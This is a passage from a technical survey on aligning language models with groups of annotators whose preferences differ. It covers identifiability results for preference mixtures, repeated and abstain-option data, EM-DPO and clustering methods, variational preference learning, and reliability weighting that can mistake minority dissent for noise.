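| Even mix of the two groups | 0.378 | 0.245 | 0.378 |
| Indifferent | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The mixed population avoids the neutral response, which is nobody's favourite, while the indifferent population picks it a third of the time. A choice among three responses gives extra information because it links two judgments by the same person. Someone who picks the formal response has ranked it above both the neutral and the casual one.

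A series expansion shows why the third option matters. If a response leads its only competitor by a small amount $t$, and if it leads two equally good competitors by $t$, the probabilities of choosing it are

$$\frac12 + \frac{t}{4} - \frac{t^3}{48} + \dots \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac13 + \frac{2t}{9} + \frac{t^2}{27} - \dots$$

respectively. In a population, each power of $t$ becomes an average across people. Opposed groups cancel in the average of $t$ and $t^3$, but not in the average of $t^2$, which is positive whenever anyone cares. The formula for pairs has no even powers after the constant, so pairwise choices carry no information about that average.

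The general theorem comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, studied choices among products by people with different tastes. They proved that such choices identify the whole distribution of $\beta$, without any assumption about its shape or the number of groups. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, one choice per person is enough if there are infinitely many people and four conditions hold:

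- Each person chooses from at least three options.
- The features of every option vary over an open set that contains zero. In other words, the data include small changes in every feature, in every combination.
- A person's weights are independent of the features of the options they see.
- The average sizes of $\beta$, $\beta^2$, $\beta^3$ and so on don't grow too fast. This is the Carleman condition, which normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy. It ensures that these averages determine the distribution.

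The last condition is mild, and developers can meet the first by changing the interface. Community Alignment already meets the first because its participants chose among four responses. The other two are harder to satisfy with text, because features such as length and detail tend to rise together, and others, such as a mention of the Pell Grant, are either present or absent. The result from Fox and colleagues requires only local variation in features, but a model that writes similar responses every time may not produce even that.

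When people choose their own prompts, their tastes are not independent of the responses they see. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that developers assign prompts at random, as they can with paid annotators. On a site like Chatbot Arena, however, the students who need a grant are the ones who ask about grants.

The theorem also depends on the choice formula, which implies that a new option takes votes from the others in proportion to their existing shares. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a standard objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. A traveller who is indifferent between a car and a red bus shouldn't become less likely to drive when an identical blue bus appears, but the formula predicts that each option will get a third of the choices. Paraphrased chatbot responses create the same problem, and they also distort Borda scores. Indifferent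 students who see two paraphrases and one different response might choose them 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, and an analyst who trusted the formula would misread this as evidence about the students' tastes.

One set of three responses isn't enough either. The shares of 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378 could also come from a single group that gives the formal and casual responses a lead of 0.43 over the neutral one. Pairwise votes would distinguish the two, because that group would choose formal over neutral 61% of the time, while the mixed population would do so 50% of the time. An analyst can separate the two explanations only by comparing several sets of responses and assuming that the same features drive people's choices in all of them.

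Weaker preferences also require more data. The shortfall in votes for the neutral response reaches twice its standard error after about 110 choices when the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but only after about 19,000 when they are 0.25, 0 and −0.25.

Another route is to collect many pairwise choices from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights are identifiable if the analyst knows that person's choice probabilities on a sufficiently varied set of pairs. Each pair gives one linear equation,

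$$\beta^\top\big(\psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2)\big) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing $y_1$. The analyst needs at least as many pairs as there are weights, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of them. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 choices, each of which shows only which response won and not the value of $p$. In practice, developers have to pool information across people, as the latent-class methods in the next section do.

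### The average reward

Anonymous comparisons also don't identify the response with the highest average reward, which might be all the admissions company wants if it doesn't care who belongs to which group. Suppose people choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(5 \times \text{utility gap})$, where utility is a reward from 0 to 1.

| Population | Win rate of $x$ | Average utility of $x$ minus that of $y$ |
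|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers $x$ by 0.025 | 53.1% | +0.025 |
| 60% prefer $x$ by 0.4 and 40% prefer $y$ by 1 | 53.1% | −0.16 |

In the second population, the win rate is $0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5)$. The minority's preference is two and a half times as strong as the majority's, so $y$ has the higher average utility. But the minority already votes for $y$ almost every time, so its votes hardly reflect how strong its preference is. The two win rates differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and changing the first gap from 0.025 to 0.02496 would make them equal.

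Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward without information about annotators. The proof assumes at least two responses and two groups, and choice probabilities that change continuously with reward gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a version for two responses and two groups whose members always pick the response they prefer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. The result from Shirali and colleagues covers any continuous choice rule, so a developer can't avoid this limit by replacing the logistic function with another smooth curve.

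A developer might hope to correct the ordinary method for disagreement without recovering the average exactly. Write $\Delta$ for a person's reward gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ for its average across people. The win rate is then roughly

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Standard training drops the second term, which depends on how much people's gaps vary. If the developer could estimate the variance, they could restore the term. But a win rate is a single number that here depends on two unknowns, so it can't determine both. Shirali and colleagues proved that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance from anonymous data. An M-estimator picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data points, as most training in machine learning does. Shirali and colleagues avoid the problem by using pairs of choices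 by the same person, which a later section describes.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes how a developer who can weight each annotator's labels separately can steer standard training to any weighted average of the annotators' reward parameters. The admissions company could, for instance, count low-income students' labels twice. If the votes are anonymous, it doesn't know which labels to reweight.

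Response times can also provide information about the strength of preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices combined with response times identify the population's average preference, even when annotators are anonymous. It uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other and chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary. Strong preferences produce fast choices, so the 40% who care a lot about $y$ would stand out by their speed. The theory assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. If some annotators are more cautious than others, their slow answers could look like weak preferences.

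### Noise, lasting disagreement and forced answers

A win rate doesn't show why people disagree, even on a single pair of responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three explanations. People may choose inconsistently, hold lasting but different preferences, or have no preference and pick something because the interface requires an answer.

In their model, each annotator has a stable type $Z$, which could be a set of values or a particular reading of the instructions. On a given question, the annotator's underlying response is $+1$ for the first option, $-1$ for the second, or $0$ for neither. The zero covers ties, refusals and cases where the person can't compare the two. Let $m(Z)$ be the average response of a type and $a(Z)$ its probability of a zero. Three numbers then describe the population:

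$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}\big(m(Z)\big), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

In the model, $\mu$ is the overall lean towards one option. Lasting disagreement is measured by $\tau$, which is how much the average response varies between types, excluding inconsistency within a type. The share of responses that express no preference is $\alpha$. If the interface allows only two answers, the model treats the answer of a person with no preference as a fair coin flip.

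Anonymous two-way choices identify $\mu$, because the win rate of the first option is $(1+\mu)/2$. Saravanan and colleagues proved that they reveal nothing else about the other two numbers beyond the limits

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2,$$

and that some population realises every combination within those limits. When essay advice wins 80% of the votes, $\mu$ is 0.6. The share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and lasting disagreement could be anything from 0 to $0.64 - \alpha$. Three populations show the range:

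| Students | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Same answer when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks essay advice 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | 68% | 0% |
| 80% always pick essay advice, 20% always pick grant information | 0.64 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 60% always pick essay advice, 40% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.40 | 80% | 40% |

The company should respond differently to each case. In the first, it can average away the noise. In the second, a minority needs something else, and in the third, nobody prefers the grant information. Saravanan and colleagues show that, for any two populations with the same win rates, every test based on anonymous votes has at least a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer for one of them.

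The last two columns of the table show which extra data would help. If the same annotator answers a question twice, with answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the covariance between the answers equals the lasting disagreement:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2.$$

An equivalent method compares how often two different people disagree with how often one person answers the same question differently when asked twice. The first rate minus the second is $\tau/2$. In the second population, two random students disagree 32% of the time and no student changes their answer, so $\tau = 2 \times 0.32 = 0.64$.

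An abstain option reveals $\alpha$ as the share of people who use it and $\mu$ as the difference between the shares choosing each response, but it doesn't reveal $\tau$. Repeated questions don't reveal $\alpha$. In the third population, for example, a company that asked every question twice but allowed no abstentions would find some lasting disagreement and might conclude that a minority wanted grant information. The company needs both kinds of data to recover all three numbers, but it can collect the extra answers from a small sample and use ordinary votes for the rest.

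Saravanan and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three kinds of question, all with the same set of win rates. When there was little lasting disagreement and few people lacked a preference ($\tau = \alpha = 0.02$), the correct action was to average out the noise. When there was a lot of lasting disagreement ($\tau = 0.35$), it was to personalise, and when many people lacked a preference ($\alpha = 0.35$), it was to ask for more information or abstain. The researchers supplied 512 anonymous votes per question, plus 2 to 64 repeated pairs and an equal number of answers with an abstain option.

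A rule that used only the anonymous votes did about as well as guessing. With repeats added, it could find the questions that called for personalising, but it couldn't tell the other cases apart. With an abstain option but no repeats, it could find the questions where people had no preference, but it couldn't separate noise from lasting disagreement. It reliably chose all three correct actions only when it had both repeats and the abstain option.

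The simulation used data generated from the model the theory assumes, so it checks the mathematics but not how people behave. Two assumptions seem particularly fragile. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make $\tau$ look larger than it is. People with no preference may not choose between the responses with equal probability. If they tend to pick the first response on the screen, or the longer one, their choices shift the win rate and the votes no longer identify even $\mu$.

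A large $\tau$ could come from annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" differently, so it also isn't proof of a group with distinct values. Because $\tau$ concerns one question at a time, it can't replace linked comparisons as evidence that the same students disagree with the majority on several questions.

### Unstable answers and several acceptable answers

Some instability in annotators' judgments may come from people who had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 such cases, with an average difference of 35 points. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

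The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the content gave people no real basis for a preference. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Only one looked like a genuine attitude that hadn't settled yet. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how often annotators lack a preference. The classification also involved judgments about the content.

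Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harm ratings that people in PluriHarms gave to prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency therefore doesn't cancel out as it would if they were flipping fair coins, which is how Saravanan and colleagues model people with no preference. These are ratings of single items, though, and someone who rates inconsistently might still choose consistently between two responses shown side by side.

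A choice can also be arbitrary because several responses are good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject responses instead of choosing between them. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, and three participants judged each response. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. Only 21 prompts had exactly one such response.

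Chua and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that different cultural frames support different answers, but the figures alone don't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which forced choices don't record. But people can accept two responses and still prefer one, so the share who would abstain from a direct comparison could be much smaller than the share who accept both.

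### Assumptions that restore identifiability

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons can still make progress by assuming more about the population. The most common assumption is that there are a few groups and that each follows its own Bradley-Terry model. With $H$ groups, population shares $\omega_h$ and group rewards $r_h$, the win rate of $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h\, \sigma\big(r_h(a) - r_h(b)\big).$$

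Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and whether even two groups are identifiable was an open question until 2022. That year, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two groups is generically identifiable from pairwise win rates if there are at least five responses. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be one. The analyst can recover both groups' rewards and their shares, but which group is called the first is arbitrary.

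The theorem requires at least five responses because with fewer, there are more unknowns than equations. With $n$ responses, each of the two groups has $n-1$ free rewards, since only differences between rewards matter, and the split between the groups adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. Each pairwise win rate gives one equation, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Four responses therefore give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine unknowns.

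| Responses | Unknowns | Win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

The equations are nonlinear, so having enough of them doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rewrote them as polynomials and used algebraic geometry to show that if such a system has a single solution at one suitable test point, it has one almost everywhere. They then checked a test point by computer. The proof covers two groups. The same count for $H$ groups suggests that an analyst would need at least $2H+1$ responses, or 21 for ten groups.

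This result is compatible with the earlier ones, even though an analyst who can recover both groups' rewards and shares can also compute the average reward, which Shirali and colleagues proved unlearnable. Their impossibility result concerns methods that have to work for every population, while generic identifiability allows exceptions and assumes exactly two groups that follow the Bradley-Terry model. One exception is the even split between opposite reward functions, where every win rate is 50% whatever the size of the rewards. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that further assumptions might make it possible to identify groups from anonymous data.

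The theorem covers populations close to an exception, but they are still a problem in practice. Suppose 52% of people assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to three of the responses, and 48% assign 0, 1 and 2. Each response then beats the next 50.9% of the time, and the first beats the third 51.5% of the time. A single group that matched the two 50.9% win rates would choose the first over the third 51.8% of the time. Even if the other win rates were known exactly, it would take about 95,000 votes on the first and third responses for the gap between 51.5% and 51.8% to reach twice its standard error. HH-RLHF contains fewer than twice that many comparisons in total, spread over a huge number of prompts.

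Chatbot data also rarely have the necessary structure. A prompt usually comes with two responses, which give one win rate instead of ten. To find groups, the developer has to assume that each group's rewards follow patterns that carry over from one prompt to another. If the assumed patterns are wrong, the error can look like an extra group. Liu and colleagues list as an open question the conditions under which such targets can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

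Rankings contain more information than separate comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by assuming that a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that two groups that choose this way are generically identifiable with four or more responses, and that the same holds if each person only picks the best of three from a pool of at least four. They explain that a ranking has an advantage because all the comparisons in it come from the same person, which links them even when that person is anonymous.

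*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) gives a theorem on generic identifiability, which allows exceptions and requires at least six items. The paper warns that analysts who fit these mixtures must be very careful about interpreting the parameters. A fitted model may predict rankings well and still describe groups that don't exist, because a different set of groups would produce the same predictions.

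*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) gives an example in which the assumptions hold and the method works. Two simulated annotators compare coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and provides 40% of the comparisons, while the other likes hot coffee and provides 60%. Nobody records who made which choice. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

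The researchers then trained a mixture of two models on the same kind of data. They started both from the same pretrained model and added a little random noise to each, since identical copies would have learned the same thing. One copy learned to serve iced coffee and the other hot coffee, even though the data had no annotator IDs. The task was easy because coffee varied in only one respect, the annotators followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the researchers knew there were two annotators.

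The same mixture method failed when Dumoulin and colleagues applied it to text. They simulated one annotator who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, using language models trained on sentences of each kind. An ordinary model trained on the combined choices wrote many medium-length sentences, which neither annotator preferred, and the mixture method didn't separate the annotators. They describe discovering annotator groups without labels as a difficult and open problem. They suggest that developers could instead give each annotator an ID and train the model to predict choices with the ID as an input.

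## Latent-class models that infer groups from choices

Annotator IDs, which Dumoulin and colleagues recommend, let an analyst look for patterns across one person's choices. A latent-class model uses these patterns to infer groups. It assumes that each annotator belongs to one of a finite number of unobserved groups, each with its own reward function, and that an annotator's choices are independent of each other once we know the group.

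### The likelihood

Suppose there are $H$ groups with population shares $\omega_h$, and let $P_h(c)$ be the probability that a member of group $h$ makes the choice $c$. If annotator $i$ made the choices $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{im}$, the probability of the whole dataset is

$$L = \prod_{i}\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_h(c_{ij}).$$

For each annotator, the formula multiplies the probabilities that one group gives to all of that person's choices. It then averages these products across the groups, weighted by their shares. Without IDs, the analyst would have to average across the groups separately for each choice:

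$$L_{\text{anonymous}} = \prod_{i}\prod_{j}\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h P_h(c_{ij}).$$

Suppose half of the students pick the more formal response 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. Formal responses win 50% of the votes, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. But two choices by the same student match 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two choices by different students. Only the first formula can use this difference.

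### Expectation-maximization

The analyst wants the shares and reward functions that make the recorded choices most probable. These would be easy to find if the groups were known, because each group could have its own model, and each person's group would be easy to guess if the models were known. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm from the 1970s, alternates between fitting the models and guessing the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with DPO in EM-DPO, which trains one policy $\pi_h$ per group. Each round has three steps.

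1. For each annotator, compute the probability of belonging to each group, given all of that person's choices and the current policies:

$$\gamma_{ih} = \frac{\omega_h \prod_j P_h(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \omega_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}.$$

2. Set each group's share $\omega_h$ to the average of $\gamma_{ih}$ across annotators.
3. Train each group's policy with DPO on everyone's choices, giving annotator $i$'s choices the weight $\gamma_{ih}$.

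The choice probabilities in the first step come from the policies themselves, as in ordinary DPO. If an annotator picks $y_w$ from the responses on the screen, then

$$P_h(c) = \frac{\big(\pi_h(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)^{\tau}}{\sum_{y} \big(\pi_h(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^{\tau}},$$

where the sum covers all the responses shown and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The formula works for two responses or more.

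Suppose an annotator from one of two equally large groups makes three choices. The first group's policy gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second group's gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is $0.336/0.396$, or about 0.85.

| Choice | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 | Weight on group 1, choices linked | Weight on group 1, this choice alone |
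|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If the three choices were anonymous, the third would count almost equally toward both policies. Because they are linked to the same annotator, it counts mostly toward the first group's policy, even though it is weak evidence of the annotator's group by itself.

The number of choices needed to infer a person's group depends on how different the groups are. Suppose two groups are the same size, and members of one pick the more formal response 60% of the time while members of the other pick it 40% of the time. An analyst who already knows these rates and assigns each annotator to the likelier group will be wrong 40% of the time after one choice. The error rate falls to 19% after 19 choices, the median in PRISM, and to about 5% after 67, the median in Community Alignment.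 *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates how strongly each annotator leans towards or against a feature of the responses. In a test with planted biases, it used about 400 judgments from each of sixty annotators and placed all of them correctly without group labels.

EM-DPO drops the prompts from its calculation because it assumes that developers assign them at random. If students write their own prompts, the formula ignores the evidence about a student's group in, for example, a question about grants.

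Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups because each group needs its own policy. *MoPLEx* (2026) uses less memory by keeping one base model and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group. It also replaces pairwise choices with rankings, using a separate Plackett-Luce model for each group. When the rankings in a dataset are too short, the base model generates more candidate responses to lengthen them.

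### Simulated tests of EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators, using Mistral 7B, a small open model. The first test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion polls. The 1,500 training annotators came from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), and each answered 32 questions. For each question, the simulation drew an answer at random from the poll results for the annotator's country and paired it with another option as the rejected answer. Simulated Mexican annotators, for instance, supported using the army against drug traffickers 84% of the time.

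The researchers compared EM-DPO with standard DPO and with a simpler clustering method called Cluster DPO. Cluster DPO represents the text of each annotator's preferred answers as a list of numbers, then uses k-means to cluster annotators with similar lists. As a benchmark, they trained a policy for each country using the true labels and a large amount of data. If a method produced several policies, they scored each country with the policy that suited it best. The table shows the share of held-out choices each method predicted correctly.

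| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Cluster DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Standard DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

Even training with the true labels raised average accuracy only from 73% with standard DPO to 74%, so any clustering method had little room to improve accuracy in this test. EM-DPO had the largest reward margins, meaning that its policies separated chosen from rejected answers the most. Its margin for Pakistan was 1.62, against 1.18 with true labels. The simulation drew each answer independently, so there were no smaller groups within a country to find, although Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. Margins also grow when a policy moves further from its starting point, even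 if it prefers the same answers.

The second test removed the links between choices by having each simulated annotator choose only once, picking the phrase that best described them, such as "act wild and crazy". Of the three personalities, two had exactly opposite reward functions and each made up 30% of the annotators. The third made up the remaining 40%. The researchers ran the test with two phrases per choice and again with three, because pairwise choices can't, even in principle, identify opposite groups.

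| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Cluster DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Cluster DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Standard DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Standard DPO did little better than guessing for the two opposite personalities, whose choices cancelled out, but it was the most accurate method without labels for the third. EM-DPO did better on the opposite pair when each comparison had three options instead of two. Its accuracy, weighted by group size, was 60% with three options and 58% with two, and standard DPO also reached 58%. With true labels, accuracy reached 74%. Chidambaram and colleagues describe three-option EM-DPO as the best performer on both accuracy and margins,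 but standard DPO was more accurate for the third personality and Cluster DPO had a larger margin for the first.

Part of the gap to the true-label benchmark may arise because the benchmark used more data. The rest is consistent with the theorem from Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice among three options can reveal the groups in an infinite population. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a few thousand such choices are enough, and one choice per person always gives little information about which group that person belongs to.

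### Hard clustering

EM splits an annotator's choices between groups in proportion to the evidence, whereas hard clustering assigns each annotator entirely to one group. Chidambaram and colleagues classify two other methods from 2024 as hard clustering. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, alternates between assigning annotators to clusters and training a model for each cluster. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) also learn one reward model per cluster. They describe this as a compromise between a single model for everyone, which is wrong about people who differ from the average, and a separate model for each person, which has too little data to learn from.

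Hard assignment can create differences where none exist. Suppose every student is indifferent between formal and casual responses, and each chooses between them at random three times. If an analyst sorts the students by which style they picked more often, the "formal" cluster will have picked formal responses 75% of the time and the "casual" cluster 25%. With enough of these students, a two-group model fitted by EM would explain the choices no better than a one-group model.

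Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used hard clustering in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical responses respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons, about 16 each. The researchers ran k-means on the average content and length of the responses each rater preferred, then trained a reward model for each cluster.

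The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match. Even so, separate reward models predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, against 46.9% for a single model. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. All three groups were the same size, so the single model's bias towards the best-served group must have had a cause other than size, although Gopinadh and colleagues describe that group as a majority.

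These groups were easy to find from the text of preferred responses because they preferred different lengths and styles. On real data, the same approach could mistake shared topics for shared tastes. In PRISM, people chose their own subjects, so clustering annotators by the content of their preferred responses may group people who asked about similar things, even if they liked different kinds of answers.

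### Continuous preferences

People's tastes may vary by degree, as the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests, so several methods give each annotator a position in a continuous space. Park and colleagues propose one such method alongside their clustering approach. They learn a short list of features from everyone's data, then estimate how much weight each annotator gives each feature. Each annotator therefore needs to supply only enough choices to estimate these few weights.

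PAL, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, uses an ideal-point model, in which an annotator prefers whichever response lies closer to their own ideal. It models each annotator's ideal as a weighted average of a few prototypes. If two prototypes have formality levels of 2 and 8 out of 10, a student with a weight of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second has an ideal of $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 8 = 3.5$. In EM-DPO, a weight of 0.75 would mean that the student probably wants 2 but might want 8. Observing more of the student's choices would push the EM-DPO weight towards 0 or 1, while the PAL weight could stay at 0.75.

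Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning in 2024. It gives each annotator a vector of numbers $z$, which the reward model takes as an extra input. A second network, the encoder, reads the annotator's choices $D_i$ and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_i)$ over possible vectors. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) builds on this approach. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the annotator's choices:

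$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(D_i \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards vectors that help predict the choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for everyone. The encoder can therefore avoid the penalty completely by ignoring the annotator's choices. If the reward model also learns to ignore $z$, which statisticians call posterior collapse, everyone gets the same reward function and the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

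*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents such a collapse. The encoder's output carried some information about annotators early in training but soon drifted to the standard normal distribution. Replacing an annotator's vector with random noise then made almost no difference to the predicted choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that the encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated robot tasks, and that the paper's own methods predicted new users' choices more accurately. Both papers propose competitors to variational preference learning, so they had a reason to look for its weaknesses. Developers who use it should still at least check whether replacing annotators' vectors with noise changes the predictions.

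### Dissent as error

Another family of models uses almost the same mathematics to infer how reliable each annotator is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair of responses has one correct preference, and that annotator $i$ reports it with probability $\rho_i$. If the current model gives probability $p$ to the annotator's choice being the correct preference, the method estimates the probability that the label is right as

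$$w = \frac{p\,\rho_i}{p\,\rho_i + (1-p)(1-\rho_i)}.$$

Training then counts the label with weight $w$ and the opposite label with weight $1-w$. The annotator's reliability becomes the average of $w$ over all their labels, and the process repeats.

Re-estimating annotators' reliability each round can work against a consistent minority. Suppose the model is 80% confident that essay advice beats grant information, and a low-income student with a starting reliability of 0.9 always picks grant information. The student's labels get a weight of 0.69 in the first round, which becomes the student's new reliability. The weight then falls to 0.36 in the second round and 0.12 in the third. From the second round on, training treats the student's votes for grant information mainly as votes for essay advice. This calculation keeps the model's confidence fixed and includes only pairs on which the student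 dissents. Agreement with the majority on other pairs would slow or stop the decline.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who flips every answer has the same choice probabilities as one with the opposite reward function, because $\sigma(-d) = 1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in reward between two responses. The two kinds of annotator therefore can't be distinguished from their choices. RE-PO treats dissent as error because it assumes that only one preference is correct.

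The assumption is sometimes right. One prompt asked for a single number, and the response labeled as preferred gave the correct number but then invented and answered a series of unrelated problems. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. The method also improved results when models were trained on MultiPref, which contains choices from 227 annotators. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 41.1% with RE-PO and 36.7% with standard DPO. Mistral 7B's rose from 28.8% with DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO.

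RE-PO gave most MultiPref annotators high reliability scores but gave some much lower ones. Cao and colleagues describe the low-scoring annotators as noisy but didn't test whether they agreed with one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that most disagreement in MultiPref comes from taste or unclear prompts, which gives reason to doubt that these annotators are noisy. The benchmark results can't show whether they are, because a single language model judges all the answers and the benchmark doesn't report results by group.

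*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same assumption in a more detailed model. It estimates how often each annotator gives each answer for each possible true preference, then averages the rates of correct answers into a reliability score. It accounts for harder comparisons, so judging many ambiguous pairs doesn't lower an annotator's score, but having different values still would.

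Members of a minority disagree with the majority in the same way, while careless annotators also disagree with each other, so agreement among dissenters can separate the two groups. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses this difference. It computes the covariance between every two annotators' answers, which measures how often they agree beyond chance, and the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix gives each annotator a weight. Annotators who answer at random should have weights near zero, and a minority opposed to the majority should have weights of the opposite sign.

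They tested the method on 15 simulated users who compared clips of a hopping robot. Eleven users wanted the robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. When the clips came from a partly trained robot, the weights separated the two groups, with one group on each side of zero. In a test with 150 users, the researchers divided the users by these weights and combined the labels within each part. The combined labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

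After more training, the robot's fastest runs were also its highest jumps. The two groups then chose the same clips, so the method found only one group, even though their reward functions hadn't changed. The method could miss differences between chatbot annotators in the same way if the responses they compare are very similar. It also requires every user to judge every pair, and few chatbot datasets come close to that.

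### The number of groups

An analyst usually has to choose the number of groups before fitting the model. Adding groups never worsens the fit to the existing data, so fit alone can't determine how many to use. Chhan and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each additional parameter. Gopinadh and colleagues tried two to six clusters and chose three by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer raters are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and their best was only 0.20, so the clusters overlapped heavily.

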